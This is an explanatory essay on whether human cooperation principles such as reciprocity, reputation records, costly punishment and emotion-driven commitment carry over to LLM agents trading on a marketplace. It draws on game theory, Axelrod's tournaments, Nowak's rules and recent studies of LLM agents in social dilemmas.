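# Do the principles of human cooperation carry over to AI agents without human motives?

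## What does it mean for a cooperation principle to carry over to AI agents?

Cooperation, as economists and biologists use the word, means giving something up so that someone else gains. People cooperate with strangers as well as relatives, and the usual explanations rely on a few principles: people return favours, guard their reputations, punish cheats and hold one another to shared norms. Researchers and engineers now build the same principles into systems of interacting AI programs. It is not obvious that the principles should work there, because among people they depend partly on gratitude, shame and loyalty, which an AI program may not have.

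Suppose a furniture maker runs an AI agent that books freight, and a haulage firm runs another that sells space on its lorries. The two agents do business every week. The haulier's agent can hold the space it has promised, or resell it at the last minute to a higher bidder and claim a breakdown. The furniture maker's agent can pay on time, or dispute an invoice without cause. The company that owns the marketplace doesn't write either agent's instructions, so it changes the marketplace instead, adding a public reputation record of kept and broken deals that every agent reads before it agrees to terms. The two agents could already practise direct reciprocity, which means helping those who have helped you. The record also lets them practise indirect reciprocity, which means helping those who are known to have helped others. The company adds the record because such records work among people.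 Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* starts from much the same situation, in which agents from different providers buy services from one another on a platform whose designer has little control over their goals.

Both programs are large language model (LLM) agents. An LLM on its own takes in text and produces text. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define the agent as the model plus a "harness", ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, calls outside tools, tracks the task's progress, and runs the loop of reasoning, acting and observing without a person stepping in. *AgentSys* (2026) similarly defines an agent as a model with planning, tool use and memory added. Memory matters a great deal for cooperation. The haulier's agent can treat a late payer differently only if somebody wrote a harness that stores last month's payments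 and shows them to the model again.

### Three games

The freight agents face a social dilemma, a situation where each party gains by not cooperating, but all do worse if nobody cooperates. Researchers study these dilemmas with small games whose payoffs they can control.

The simplest example is the donation game. In the version in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), a donor either pays a cost c to give a receiver a larger benefit b, or does nothing. In the example used here, b = 3 and c = 1, and two players decide simultaneously whether to give to each other.

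| | The other player gives | The other player does not give |
|---|---|---|
| You give | 2 for you, 2 for them | −1 for you, 3 for them |
| You do not give | 3 for you, −1 for them | 0 for you, 0 for them |

If the other player gives, you get 3 by withholding and 2 by giving. If the other player withholds, you get 0 by withholding and −1 by giving. Giving always leaves you one point worse off, so two players who each maximise their own score both end up with 0, although both would get 2 if they gave. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, in which the payoff for exploiting a cooperator (T) exceeds the payoff for mutual cooperation (R), which exceeds the payoff for mutual defection (P), which exceeds the payoff for being exploited (S). *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) gives the general form as T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, where b is what the recipient gains and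 c is what the giver loses. Here the payoffs are 3 > 2 > 0 > −1, and the order holds whenever b > c > 0. The same paper explains that studies of reputation favour the donation game because it isolates the question of how an onlooker should revise a donor's standing after seeing a single act.

A public goods game extends the problem to a group. Four players hold 10 units each and choose how much to contribute to a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally, so each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every player, including the contributor. A contributor therefore loses 0.6 on each unit, while the group gains 0.6. If all four contribute everything, each finishes with 16. If one player keeps all 10 units and the others contribute everything, the free rider finishes with 22 and the contributors with 12. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 10. The numbers vary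 between studies. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares ways of sustaining cooperation among LLM agents, uses three players and a multiplier of 1.5, which returns 0.5 per unit to the contributor and slightly weakens the incentive to free ride.

In a common-pool resource game, players take from a shared stock instead of contributing to one, and whatever they leave carries over to the next round. Suppose five boats fish a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left each season double by the next, up to that limit. Starting with a full lake, the boats can each take 10 tonnes a season indefinitely. If one boat takes 20 while the others take 10, it gains 10 tonnes at once but leaves only 40 in the lake. These regrow to 80, so the sustainable catch falls from 50 tonnes a season to 40, and the boat that took more bears a fifth of that loss.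 Unlike in a public goods game, the players can destroy the resource permanently, because a stock fished down to nothing does not regrow. Researchers also test LLM agents in this kind of game; *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) does so in a simulation called GovSim.

### From a research programme to a market

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, set out the research programme that most of this work builds on. They criticised machine learning researchers for concentrating on games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where the players have no reason to cooperate, and proposed that AI researchers borrow from the sciences of human cooperation. They describe reputation as a kind of collateral, which a party can stake when dealing with a stranger because a good name is valuable. Their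 examples of working reputation systems, including those of eBay and Amazon, are human ones.

In the same paper, Dafoe and colleagues warned that settings with non-human agents "are likely to possess markedly different dynamics", since machines may exchange far more information, respond more quickly to one another's strategies and keep closer to rational calculation than people do. The borrowing has tended to go further than this warning would justify. In 2020 the warning was a guess about agents that mostly did not exist. Researchers then had to build a learning program for each game and each set of rules, so it was hard to say what "the same agent" would do if the rules changed. An LLM agent can read any rules written in words. Tewolde and colleagues point out that this let them test the same six models under several cooperation mechanisms, which are features of a situation, such as repetition,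 a reputation record or a contract, that make cooperation worthwhile.

Meanwhile, engineers have already begun applying principles of human cooperation to AI agents. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) describes identity and reputation as key infrastructure for an "Internet of agents" and cites evidence that reputation can restore cooperation after self-interest has broken it down.

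### Three claims in one sentence

The statement that reputation works for AI agents as it does for people combines at least three separate claims, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

*Same behaviour* is the claim that agents act as people do in the same dilemma. *Same effect* is the claim that a mechanism that raises cooperation among people also raises it among agents. *Same cause* is the claim that the mechanism raises cooperation in both for the same reason.

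Different readers need a principle to carry over in different senses. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) distinguishes LLM agents that deal directly with people and other agents from those that stand in for human subjects in research. A social scientist who wants stand-ins needs at least *same behaviour*. The owner of the freight marketplace can do without it, because the record serves its purpose if it cuts the number of broken deals, even if the agents treat each other in ways no human trader would.

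*Same behaviour* can hold without *same effect*. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from rerunning a large human experiment with LLM agents. In the original, more than 1,200 people, divided between two networks, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. The main comparison used the model whose overall cooperation came closest to the human data. In one version, players kept the same neighbours throughout; in the other, neighbours changed every round, which removed most of the chance to reward or punish a particular player. On the more irregular network, people cooperated in 40.5 per cent of rounds with fixed neighbours and 32.2 per cent with changing ones, while agents cooperated in 31.4 per cent with fixed neighbours and 36.1 per cent with changing ones. Averaged across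 the two versions, people and agents look nearly alike, at 36 and 34 per cent, but fixed neighbours went with about 8 points more cooperation among people and about 5 points less among agents.

The evidence for that reversal is limited, because the fixed-neighbour curve comes from a single simulated run, and on the other network, a regular grid, both groups cooperated more when neighbours were fixed. But an older study points the same way. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2024) found that people cooperated more when they kept the same two neighbours on a ring, while GPT-4 cooperated more when its partners changed at random. The result is dated, since it comes from 2024 models instructed to pretend to be human, but it still shows that a mechanism can depend on something in the players that comparing average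 cooperation does not reveal.

Conversely, a mechanism can work on agents that behave quite unlike people when it is absent. In the one-off dilemmas of *CoopEval*, the recent models defected nearly every time, unlike people in laboratory experiments. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the six models averaged 0.072. When the same two agents met repeatedly, the average rose to 0.587. Repetition also raises cooperation among people, so *same effect* holds here but *same behaviour* does not.

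It is harder to say whether *same cause* holds in that experiment, and there are reasons to doubt it. Human cooperation in repeated games depends heavily on how likely another round is, which *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) calls the parameter that governs cooperation most strongly. The paper also reports earlier findings that GPT-4 did not respond to this likelihood and that two GPT-3.5 agents hardly did. The GPT-3.5 agents nonetheless cooperated at high rates and often played tit-for-tat, a strategy common among people, which opens by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Tewolde and colleagues found the same lack of response in newer models when they set the chance of another round at 70, 80 and 90 per cent.

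That last result counts against a human-like response to the future, but it does not show that the agents ignored the future. The prisoner's dilemma they played was a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, and one point added to every payoff. In this game, once the chance of another round reaches 50 per cent, a purely calculating player has reason to cooperate with a partner who would retaliate. All three settings were above 50 per cent, so an agent that worked out its interests perfectly would also have behaved alike at all three. A run at 30 per cent would have been more informative.

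The agents' written reasoning is more consistent with calculation than with human feeling. Across the mechanisms, the agents most often justified their choices by their own payoff and by the strategic equilibrium, a pattern of play in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. They almost never cited dislike of unequal outcomes or conformity to social norms. But the experimenters had told every agent to maximise its own points, and an agent under that instruction will tend to write about points regardless of what produces its choice.

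### Why the cause matters

There is a reasonable argument that we don't need to know why a cooperation mechanism works. Tewolde calls the mechanisms "morality-agnostic" because they change payoffs, and so should influence any agent that pursues its own payoff, with or without a conscience. If that is right, the owner of the freight marketplace doesn't need to know why the record works.

Problems arise when conditions change. Suppose the owner tries the record for three months, with every agent trading under one fixed name, and broken deals fall by half. One possible explanation is that the haulier's agent weighs the orders it would lose if its record went bad. Another is that its model learned from millions of pages of human writing about online selling that sellers with public ratings keep their word, and it follows that pattern whether or not it has anything to lose. During the trial, nobody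 could tell which explanation was correct.

The haulier could also retire an agent with a bad record and start a new one under a clean name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes this weakness. A human trader who cheats may face legal liability, exclusion from the platform or a lasting bad name, while an owner can abandon an agent and replace it at low cost. If the agent behaved well out of calculation, the record stops working once new names are easy to get. If it was following a learned pattern, easy access to new names may do no harm, but a change in the record's wording, or an instruction from the haulier to put profit first, could suddenly undo the record's effect. A human seller's good conduct may survive all these changes for a while, because it rests partly on motives they don't affect.

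*Institutional AI* (2026) cautiously relies on formal sanctions alone, because AI systems may lack reliable counterparts to the moral commitments, emotions and concern for reputation that keep people to a norm. This approach does not require *same cause*, but the owner still needs *same effect* to hold in the open market as well as in the trial. The easiest way to find out whether it does is to repeat the trial with agents whose owners may rename them at any time.

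## What does reciprocity need in order to work?

Traders can return good or bad treatment only to someone they recognise, so a haulier who gives a badly behaved agent a new name with no bad record undermines reciprocity. Biologists and social scientists have worked out what else reciprocity needs. Their theory assumes very little about the players' minds, so it is the best reason to think that reciprocity could carry over to AI agents.

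*The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (Trivers, 1971) showed how natural selection can favour animals that help unrelated animals, even though helping puts them at an immediate disadvantage to those that take help and give none. If helpers stop helping those that give nothing back, cheats lose later help that is worth more than what they saved by not helping. The paper applies this model to warning cries in birds, to cleaning symbioses (where one animal picks parasites off another), and to people. Trivers explained human gratitude and guilt as adaptations that regulate the exchange, but the same model covers animals that may have neither.

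### The chance of another round

Suppose two players play the donation game repeatedly, with b = 3 and c = 1. After each round, they play another with probability w, so a game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, or ten rounds when w = 0.9. Each player uses either the copying strategy (tit-for-tat) or constant defection, which never gives.

Two tit-for-tat players give in every round. Each earns b − c per round, and later rounds count for less because the game may have ended by then:

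(b − c) + w(b − c) + w²(b − c) + … = (b − c)/(1 − w)

A constant defector who meets a tit-for-tat player takes b in the first round and gets nothing afterwards, since the partner stops giving. Tit-for-tat is therefore the better reply to tit-for-tat when

(b − c)/(1 − w) > b

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c > b − wb, which simplifies to w > c/b. In the example, the chance of another round must exceed one third. At w = 0.2, tit-for-tat earns 2.5 and constant defection earns 3. Tit-for-tat earns 4 at w = 0.5 and 20 at w = 0.9, while constant defection still earns 3. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives w > c/b as the general rule for direct reciprocity. The same rule gives the 50 per cent threshold in the game that Tewolde and colleagues set their LLM agents, where b was 2 and c was 1.

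A player who gives loses c now and gains b in the next round, if there is one. Defecting once and then going back to giving saves c and loses b with probability w, so in this game occasional defection stops being worthwhile at the same value of w as constant defection. With other payoffs, the two thresholds can differ. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the book that made tit-for-tat famous, used 5 points for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. With those numbers, constant defection stops being worthwhile once w exceeds one half, but alternating between defection and cooperation remains worthwhile until w reaches two thirds.

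A high enough w can sustain cooperation but can't start it. A lone tit-for-tat player among constant defectors gives once to each partner and gets nothing back, so it loses a point in every game while the defectors stay at 0. Axelrod argued that reciprocators can establish themselves in small clusters. At w = 0.9, two reciprocators earn 20 points each in a game together, and each loses only 1 point in a game with a defector, so newcomers who play just 5 per cent of their games with one another do better than the defectors around them.

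The players also mustn't know which round will be the last. In a known last round, neither player can be punished later for defecting, so both defect. Each can foresee this in the round before, so defection is the best move there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. A freight contract with a fixed final delivery has this weakness unless the two firms expect to sign another.

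### Axelrod's tournaments

The derivation compares only two strategies, but a partner might use any of thousands. To test a wider range, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Each program could read the history of its current game before it moved. Axelrod received fourteen entries from five academic disciplines and added a program that moved at random. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself. Two programs that cooperated throughout would score 600 each, and two that defected throughout would score 200 each.

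Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted, was the simplest entry and won with an average score of 504. The eight highest-scoring programs, which averaged between 472 and 504, never defected first, except in some cases in the last couple of rounds. All the other programs did defect first, and the best of them averaged 401.

The program Joss illustrates how the others lost points. Joss played tit-for-tat, except that after its partner cooperated, it still defected one time in ten. Against tit-for-tat, Joss first defected without provocation on move six, and the two programs then took turns defecting, each copying the other's last move. After Joss did so again on move 25, both programs defected for the remaining 175 moves. Joss finished with 241 points and tit-for-tat with 236, less than half of what each would have earned if both had cooperated throughout.

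Axelrod circulated these results and held a second tournament, which drew 62 entries from six countries. This time every move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so no program could time a final defection. Tit-for-tat won again, although all the entrants knew it had won before. A more lenient version, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it, but it came 24th in the second. One of its opponents, Tester, was built to look for lenient partners and never defected twice in a row, so it could exploit the lenient program without triggering retaliation. Axelrod had already proved that when w is high enough, no strategy is best regardless of what the other player does.

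He then simulated many generations in which each program's share of the population grew or shrank with its score. Harrington, an exploitative program that had finished in the top fifteen, gained ground for about two hundred generations. By then the programs it exploited were dying out, and by the thousandth generation Harrington had died out too. Tit-for-tat had the largest share and was still growing faster than any other program.

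### What the players could do without

According to Axelrod, reciprocity doesn't require players to be rational, try to maximise their rewards or choose consciously. Their strategies may come from habit, instinct or imitation. The players don't need to be friends either. In the trenches of the First World War, soldiers often defied their high commands by avoiding shooting to kill as long as the enemy did the same. The same small units faced each other for long periods, so the soldiers dealt repeatedly with people they had good reason to dislike.

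In a chapter with the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton, which grew out of their 1981 paper in *Science*, Axelrod argued that reciprocity doesn't require foresight either. Bacteria respond to chemical changes that other organisms cause and can pass on their way of responding to their descendants, so selection can favour reciprocity even when no player foresees anything. Reciprocity also doesn't need a central authority to enforce it. Tit-for-tat doesn't even require trust, because a player who follows it is never more than one favour behind its partner.

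The strongest case that reciprocity doesn't depend on human psychology comes from simple programs and bacteria. If they can sustain it, an LLM agent's lack of gratitude or loyalty doesn't by itself show that the agent can't.

People did more in the tournaments than the list suggests. They chose which strategies to write, and they learned from the results. Axelrod's report on the first tournament explained that strategies scored well if they never defected first, and 39 of the 62 entries in the second tournament followed that rule. But the points made no difference to how tit-for-tat played, because the program copies its partner's last move without consulting its score. If Axelrod had cut the chance of another round to one in ten, tit-for-tat would have made the same choices and lost to constant defection.

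The condition w > c/b predicts whether a tit-for-tat player will score well enough to last, not what it will do. The score matters only if something acts on it. Axelrod's procedure did so in the simulated generations, and the people who wrote the programs did so between the two tournaments.

The tournaments also excluded mistakes, in which a program misreads a move or makes one by accident. Nowak explains that one accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players sets off a long run of retaliation, much like the one with Joss. Generous tit-for-tat limits the damage by sometimes cooperating after a defection, with probability 1 − c/b, or two thirds in the example. That much leniency is safe only if the game is very likely to continue. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024) puts the highest safe probability for a cooperative population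 at 1 − c/(wb), which falls to one third when w = 0.5. Above that limit, defectors go unpunished too often for cooperation to last.

Another remedy is win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats its last move if it did well and changes it if it did badly. Suppose two players use this strategy and one defects by accident. That player did well, so it defects again, while its partner did badly and switches to defection. Both then do badly and switch back, so they are cooperating again two rounds after the mistake. Nowak reports that this strategy maintains cooperation better than tit-for-tat, though tit-for-tat is good at starting cooperation where nearly everybody defects.

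### A record in place of a second meeting

Direct reciprocity is no help to two traders who will never meet again. Indirect reciprocity can help if later partners know how each of them behaved, and the condition for it closely resembles the one for direct reciprocity. Let q be the probability that a player knows the other's record. Cooperators give unless they know that the record is bad, and defectors never give. When two cooperators meet, each earns b − c. A defector who meets a cooperator gets b only if the cooperator doesn't know the record, which makes (1 − q)b on average. Cooperating pays better when

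b − c > (1 − q)b

and this simplifies to q > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, players must know the record in more than a third of their meetings. Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’*, confirmed on recalculating that direct and indirect reciprocity have the same payoff matrix, so q simply takes the place of w.

The derivation assumes that defectors, and only defectors, get bad records. Writing a rule that achieves this is surprisingly hard. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, studied the simplest candidate, image scoring, which raises a player's score for giving and lowers it for refusing. On the freight marketplace, a timber merchant's agent might sensibly turn away a haulier's agent that has broken several deals. Image scoring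 lowers the merchant's score for refusing, so other traders start to turn the merchant away and lose points in their turn. If the merchant deals with the cheat to protect its own score, cheats go unpunished. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* calls this the "Achilles heel" of image scoring.

The remedy is to let traders refuse a cheat without penalty. The economist Robert Sugden proposed a rule called standing, which *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes as follows. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it by failing to help someone who is in good standing. Refusing someone in bad standing does no harm. A stricter rule comes from Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*. Stern judging also gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps a bad player. In their simplest forms, the three rules judge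 a single act like this:

| What the player did | Image scoring | Standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good player | good | good | good |
| Refused a good player | bad | bad | bad |
| Helped a bad player | good | good | bad |
| Refused a bad player | bad | good | good |

*Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (2023) divides a norm into an assessment rule for judging others and an action rule for deciding whom to help. If reputations are either good or bad, the assessment rule can depend on the donor's reputation, the recipient's reputation and what the donor did, which makes eight cases and 256 possible rules. The action rule can depend on the player's own reputation and the partner's, which makes four cases and 16 rules. Ohtsuki and Iwasa, in *The leading eight*, searched all 4,096 combinations and found only eight that keep cooperation stable. These eight lead to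 full cooperation when errors are rare. Under all of them, a good player who refuses to help a bad one keeps a good reputation.

People don't seem to follow the theory closely here. In *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020), people who judged everyday scenarios rated justified refusals to help as neither good nor bad. If human reputation works without the approval that the models require, either something else supports it or the models omit part of how people judge one another. Either way, a designer who copies the human habit for AI agents can't count on the stability that the models predict for the leading eight norms.

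A rule about justified refusals also needs more than a list of kept and broken deals, because the record has to show whom a trader refused and what standing that party had at the time. In *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity*, Okada (2020) warns that players who punish a cheat may still lose reputation if others misread their intent.

Errors can eliminate the advantage of having a record. In the model that Pal and colleagues use, everyone watches every dealing, but each onlooker sometimes misreads it. With 50 players, b = 3 and c = 1, if onlookers misread 1 per cent of dealings, indirect reciprocity can sustain cooperation even when two given players have only about a 1 per cent chance of meeting again. If they misread 30 per cent, the required chance rises to about 8 per cent. If they misread a third, it rises to one in three, the same as with no record.

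### Nowak's five rules

Nowak described five ways cooperation can evolve, including direct and indirect reciprocity, and gave a condition for each in terms of b and c.

| Mechanism | Condition | With b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection: relatives help one another | r > c/b, where r is the chance of sharing a gene | Brothers (1/2) qualify, cousins (1/8) don't |
| Direct reciprocity | w > c/b | The chance of another round exceeds one third |
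| Indirect reciprocity | q > c/b | The chance of knowing the record exceeds one third |
| Network reciprocity: cooperators cluster together | b/c > k, where k is the average number of neighbours | Players average fewer than three neighbours |
| Group selection: cooperative groups grow and split faster | b/c > 1 + n/m, for m groups of at most n members | n is less than twice m |

None of the five conditions includes a motive. Network reciprocity doesn't require memory either, since its cooperators help all their neighbours regardless of what the neighbours did before. But Nowak measures b and c in fitness, meaning their effect on how many genetic or cultural successors a player leaves. Payoffs in these models therefore change who plays later.

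### What has to be in place

Reciprocity can work without human motives as long as the players and their situation meet the following conditions. Bacteria meet them through biology, but somebody has to arrange them for AI agents.

1. *Repetition.* The players must be likely enough to deal again, with no last round that they can see coming. Under direct reciprocity they deal again with the same partner. Under indirect reciprocity any later partner will do, provided that partner knows the record.

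2. *Recognition.* Axelrod assumed that players can tell one partner from another. Suppose instead that a partner recognises a returning cheat only some of the time, and treats an unrecognised one as a newcomer. The chance of another round must then be multiplied by the chance of recognition, and the product must exceed c/b. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, partners must recognise a cheat in at least 37 per cent of later meetings, and an owner who can rename an agent at will can push the figure to zero.

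3. *Memory.* Tit-for-tat has to store one move for each partner. Indirect reciprocity depends on what *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* calls a group's collective memories. Among people, Nowak argues, it takes language and gossip to build these up. A public record can do the same job on a marketplace, if the agents' harnesses fetch it and the traders agree on how to judge what it contains. That agreement may be hard to get: *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* points out that human standards of good behaviour vary widely between cultures.

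4. *Payoffs with consequences.* What a player gains or loses must affect either what it does next or whether it stays in the game. If a haulier's agent loses orders because of its bad record, but nobody shows it the losses and the haulier never replaces or rewrites it, the record gives the agent no reason to change. It can still protect other traders, who can read it and go elsewhere.

5. *Selection or learning.* Some process must make successful strategies more common. Axelrod suggested that learning, imitation and the removal of unsuccessful players can all do this in human affairs, and that players with foresight who understand the theory can get there faster. The process can also fail where cooperation would be stable. In simulations by Pal and colleagues, players who mainly imitated others often ended up defecting even under favourable conditions, because they came to treat each partner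 according to how the last one had treated them. Programs that learn by trial and error are sensitive to their settings as well. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, traced cooperation between two such learners to a strong weight on future rewards, little random exploration and a small learning rate, meaning that each result changed their strategy only slightly.

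## What do emotions, identity and moral attachment do in human cooperation?

Flycatchers, small birds that attack owls in groups, return favours selectively. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment in which each of 32 pairs could attack an owl near one of two other pairs, only one of which had helped them earlier. Thirty pairs helped the pair that had helped them, two stayed at their nest, and none helped the other pair.

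Biologists explain such behaviour in two ways. An ultimate explanation gives the reason selection favoured it. Birds that return help are helped again, and so leave more offspring. A proximate explanation describes what makes the bird act at that moment, such as recognising a neighbour and remembering what it did. The condition w > c/b is part of the ultimate explanation.

Emotions and moral attitudes directly motivate much of human cooperation. *A Natural History of Human Morality* treats morality as a set of proximate mechanisms, including processes of thought, social interaction and self-control. These can be unselfish even if they evolved because they benefited the individuals who had them. The philosopher Rosas argues that reciprocal altruism isn't altruism in the biological sense, because it benefits the helper in the long run, but treats psychological altruism as a separate question.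 Someone who sits up with a sick friend may have an other-regarding preference, which means giving weight to the friend's outcome for its own sake. Another visitor may come only because she wants a favour next month, which is instrumental cooperation, and a record of their visits wouldn't reveal this difference in motive.

### Emotions as regulators and commitments

In his 1971 paper, Trivers asked what each human emotion might do for an exchange of favours. Gratitude depends on how much the giver gave up or risked and how much the favour helped, so people feel they owe more for a dangerous rescue than for a trivial loan. Moralistic anger makes a helper stop giving to someone who never gives back, and it threatens the cheat with worse than losing that help. Guilt prompts a cheat to make amends before the partner breaks off the relationship. Two tit-for-tat programs have no such way to repair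 cooperation after one defects by accident.

Trivers also expected people to fake these emotions. A cheat who convincingly fakes remorse gets a second chance while giving up little, so selection should favour people who distrust emotions that seem insincere.

Emotions can also make threats and promises believable, as the economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988). He imagined a man whose acquaintance wants his $200 briefcase. If the acquaintance steals it, the owner can recover it only by going to court for a day, which would cost him $300 in lost earnings. An owner who weighs up the costs will let the matter drop, and a thief who knows this will steal the briefcase. But if the thief knows that the owner would be angry enough to sue at a loss, he will leave it alone, and the owner won't lose the day's earnings. Guilt can work similarly for a trader who could cheat undetected.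 If others can tell that cheating would make her miserable, they can safely offer her deals that they would refuse to a calculating partner.

The argument depends on other people being able to see the disposition. Anyone can claim to have a bad temper or a strong conscience, so Frank relied on signs that are hard to fake, such as blushing and facial expressions. With Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, he later found that people who had talked for half an hour could predict one another's choices in a prisoner's dilemma better than chance. This gives the argument some support, though the conversations may have revealed much besides emotion. An LLM agent can write an angry message as easily as a calm one, regardless of any emotion-like states its model may have, so its partners would need other evidence of commitment.

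### Punishing at a loss

Frank's angry owner pays to punish a thief. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether people engage in such costly punishment, paying to reduce the payoff of a player who did not cooperate. In their 2000 experiment, groups of four played a public goods game. Each player received 20 units per round, and the return was 0.4 per unit, as in the earlier example. Participants played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the punishment rounds, they saw what the others had contributed and could then pay to reduce a particular player's earnings.

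When groups changed every round, contributions averaged 3.7 units without punishment and 11.5 with it. More than four in five players contributed everything in the final round with punishment when groups stayed the same. Fixed groups give a selfish player some reason to punish early, because a punished free rider may contribute more to the punisher's group later.

Fehr and Gächter removed that reason in 2002 by running the game with 240 students and rearranging the groups so that nobody met the same person twice. A player could spend 1 unit to reduce another player's earnings by 3. A free rider who kept all 20 units instead of contributing them gained 12, so the other three players could cancel that gain by spending 4 units between them, but each of the three would be better off if the other two paid.

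Even so, 84 per cent of the students punished someone at least once, and most of the punishment came from above-average contributors and fell on below-average ones. In the last round without punishment, 59 per cent contributed nothing. In the last round with it, 39 per cent contributed everything and 78 per cent gave at least 15 units. Elster (2005) points out that players in such designs can't benefit from the better behaviour their punishment induces, though third parties who meet the punished player later can. This is why Fehr called such punishment altruistic.

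Anger is the obvious proximate explanation for why people punish free riders. When Fehr and Gächter asked students to imagine a free rider in a generous group and rate how angry they would feel from 1 to 7, 47 per cent answered 6 or 7 and another 37 per cent answered 5. Answers about an imagined case can't show that anger caused the punishment. Better evidence comes from a 2005 study by Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser, in which people could reject an unfair split of money at a cost to themselves. They did so much less often if they could also send the other player a written message. Having another way to express their anger seems to have made them less inclined to punish.

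The evolutionary explanation is less settled. Price (2002) observes that experiments of this kind leave the evolution of collective action as mysterious as before, because punishers take a loss they are unlikely to recover. *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* (2000) offers a model in which people who cooperate and punish can spread through a population of non-reciprocators, although non-reciprocators still make up about 20 per cent of the population in one simulation. This behaviour, which the paper describes as "more punishing than kind", leaves the individual worse off but benefits the group.

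Punishment doesn't always benefit the group. In a study published in 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a similar game in sixteen cities. In some, including Athens and Muscat, players spent heavily on punishing people who had contributed at least as much as they had, and punishment did little to raise contributions. Anger makes people willing to punish, but something else has to direct the punishment at free riders, and the cities differed in how well that worked.

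### Matching what others give

Without punishment, contributions in public goods games usually fall from round to round. One explanation is that most people are conditional cooperators, who raise or lower their contributions as others do.

Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr tested this in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001). They had 44 students play the same game once. Each student filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each average contribution the other three players might make, from 0 to 20 units. A random draw picked one player in each group whose table would count, so everyone had reason to fill it in seriously.

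| Type | Share of students | What their table showed |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 50% | Contributions rose with those of the others |
| Free riders | 30% | Nothing, whatever the others gave |
| Hump-shaped | 14% | Contributions rose until the others gave about half, then fell |
| Others | 6% | No clear pattern |

The game had only one round, so a student couldn't be matching the others to encourage them to contribute again. This distinguishes conditional cooperation from tit-for-tat, which looks similar but benefits a player only if there is a later round.

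Most conditional cooperators also gave slightly less than the others did, which is enough to produce the decline. If everyone gives 80 per cent of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions that start at 10 units fall to 8, then 6.4, and reach 1.3 by round ten. Free riders speed up the fall. A group can therefore stop cooperating even though most of its members would have contributed if the others had.

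Some of this matching may come from confusion. In *Conditional Cooperation and Confusion in Public-Goods Experiments* (Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West, 2016), people played the game with computers, which gained nothing from a contribution. Many still matched the computers' contributions, which a concern for fairness to other people can't explain, and some of them had misunderstood the payoffs. The shares in the table are therefore better evidence of how people behave than of why they behave that way.

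### Who counts as "us"

People's willingness to cooperate also depends on who benefits. In *Explaining Discussion-Induced Cooperation* (1988), John Orbell, Alphons van de Kragt and Robyn Dawes examined this by randomly dividing fourteen strangers into two groups of seven and giving each person $6 to keep or give away. The experimenters doubled each gift to $12 and split it equally among six other people. In some sessions those six were the rest of the giver's group, and in others they belonged to the other group. Choices were anonymous, and some groups could talk beforehand.

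A gift cost the giver $6 and produced $12, whichever group received it. Without discussion, fewer than four in ten people gave, whether the money went to their own group or the other one. After discussion, more than two thirds gave when the money went to their own group, but only about three in ten did when it went to the other. If discussion had simply made people feel more obliged to give, it should have raised giving to the other group by about as much.

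Either a sense of belonging or an expectation of return could explain the result. People who have just heard their group agree to give may expect the others to give, and want to match them. Toshio Yamagishi and Toko Kiyonari (2000), in *The Group as the Container of Generalized Reciprocity*, tried to separate the two explanations using almost meaningless groups. Players cooperated more with members of their own group when both moved at once. When the partner would see the first player's choice before replying, group membership made little difference to that first choice, because the player could now count on direct reciprocity. On this account, a group label is useful partly because people can use it to judge whom to expect cooperation from.

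### The dispute over intuition

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak argued in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012) that emotions and group loyalties act before people have time to calculate. In their account, cooperation usually benefits people in daily life, so they acquire a habit of cooperating and bring it into one-off games, where reflection can then override it. Participants who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more to a common pot than those who had to wait at least ten seconds.

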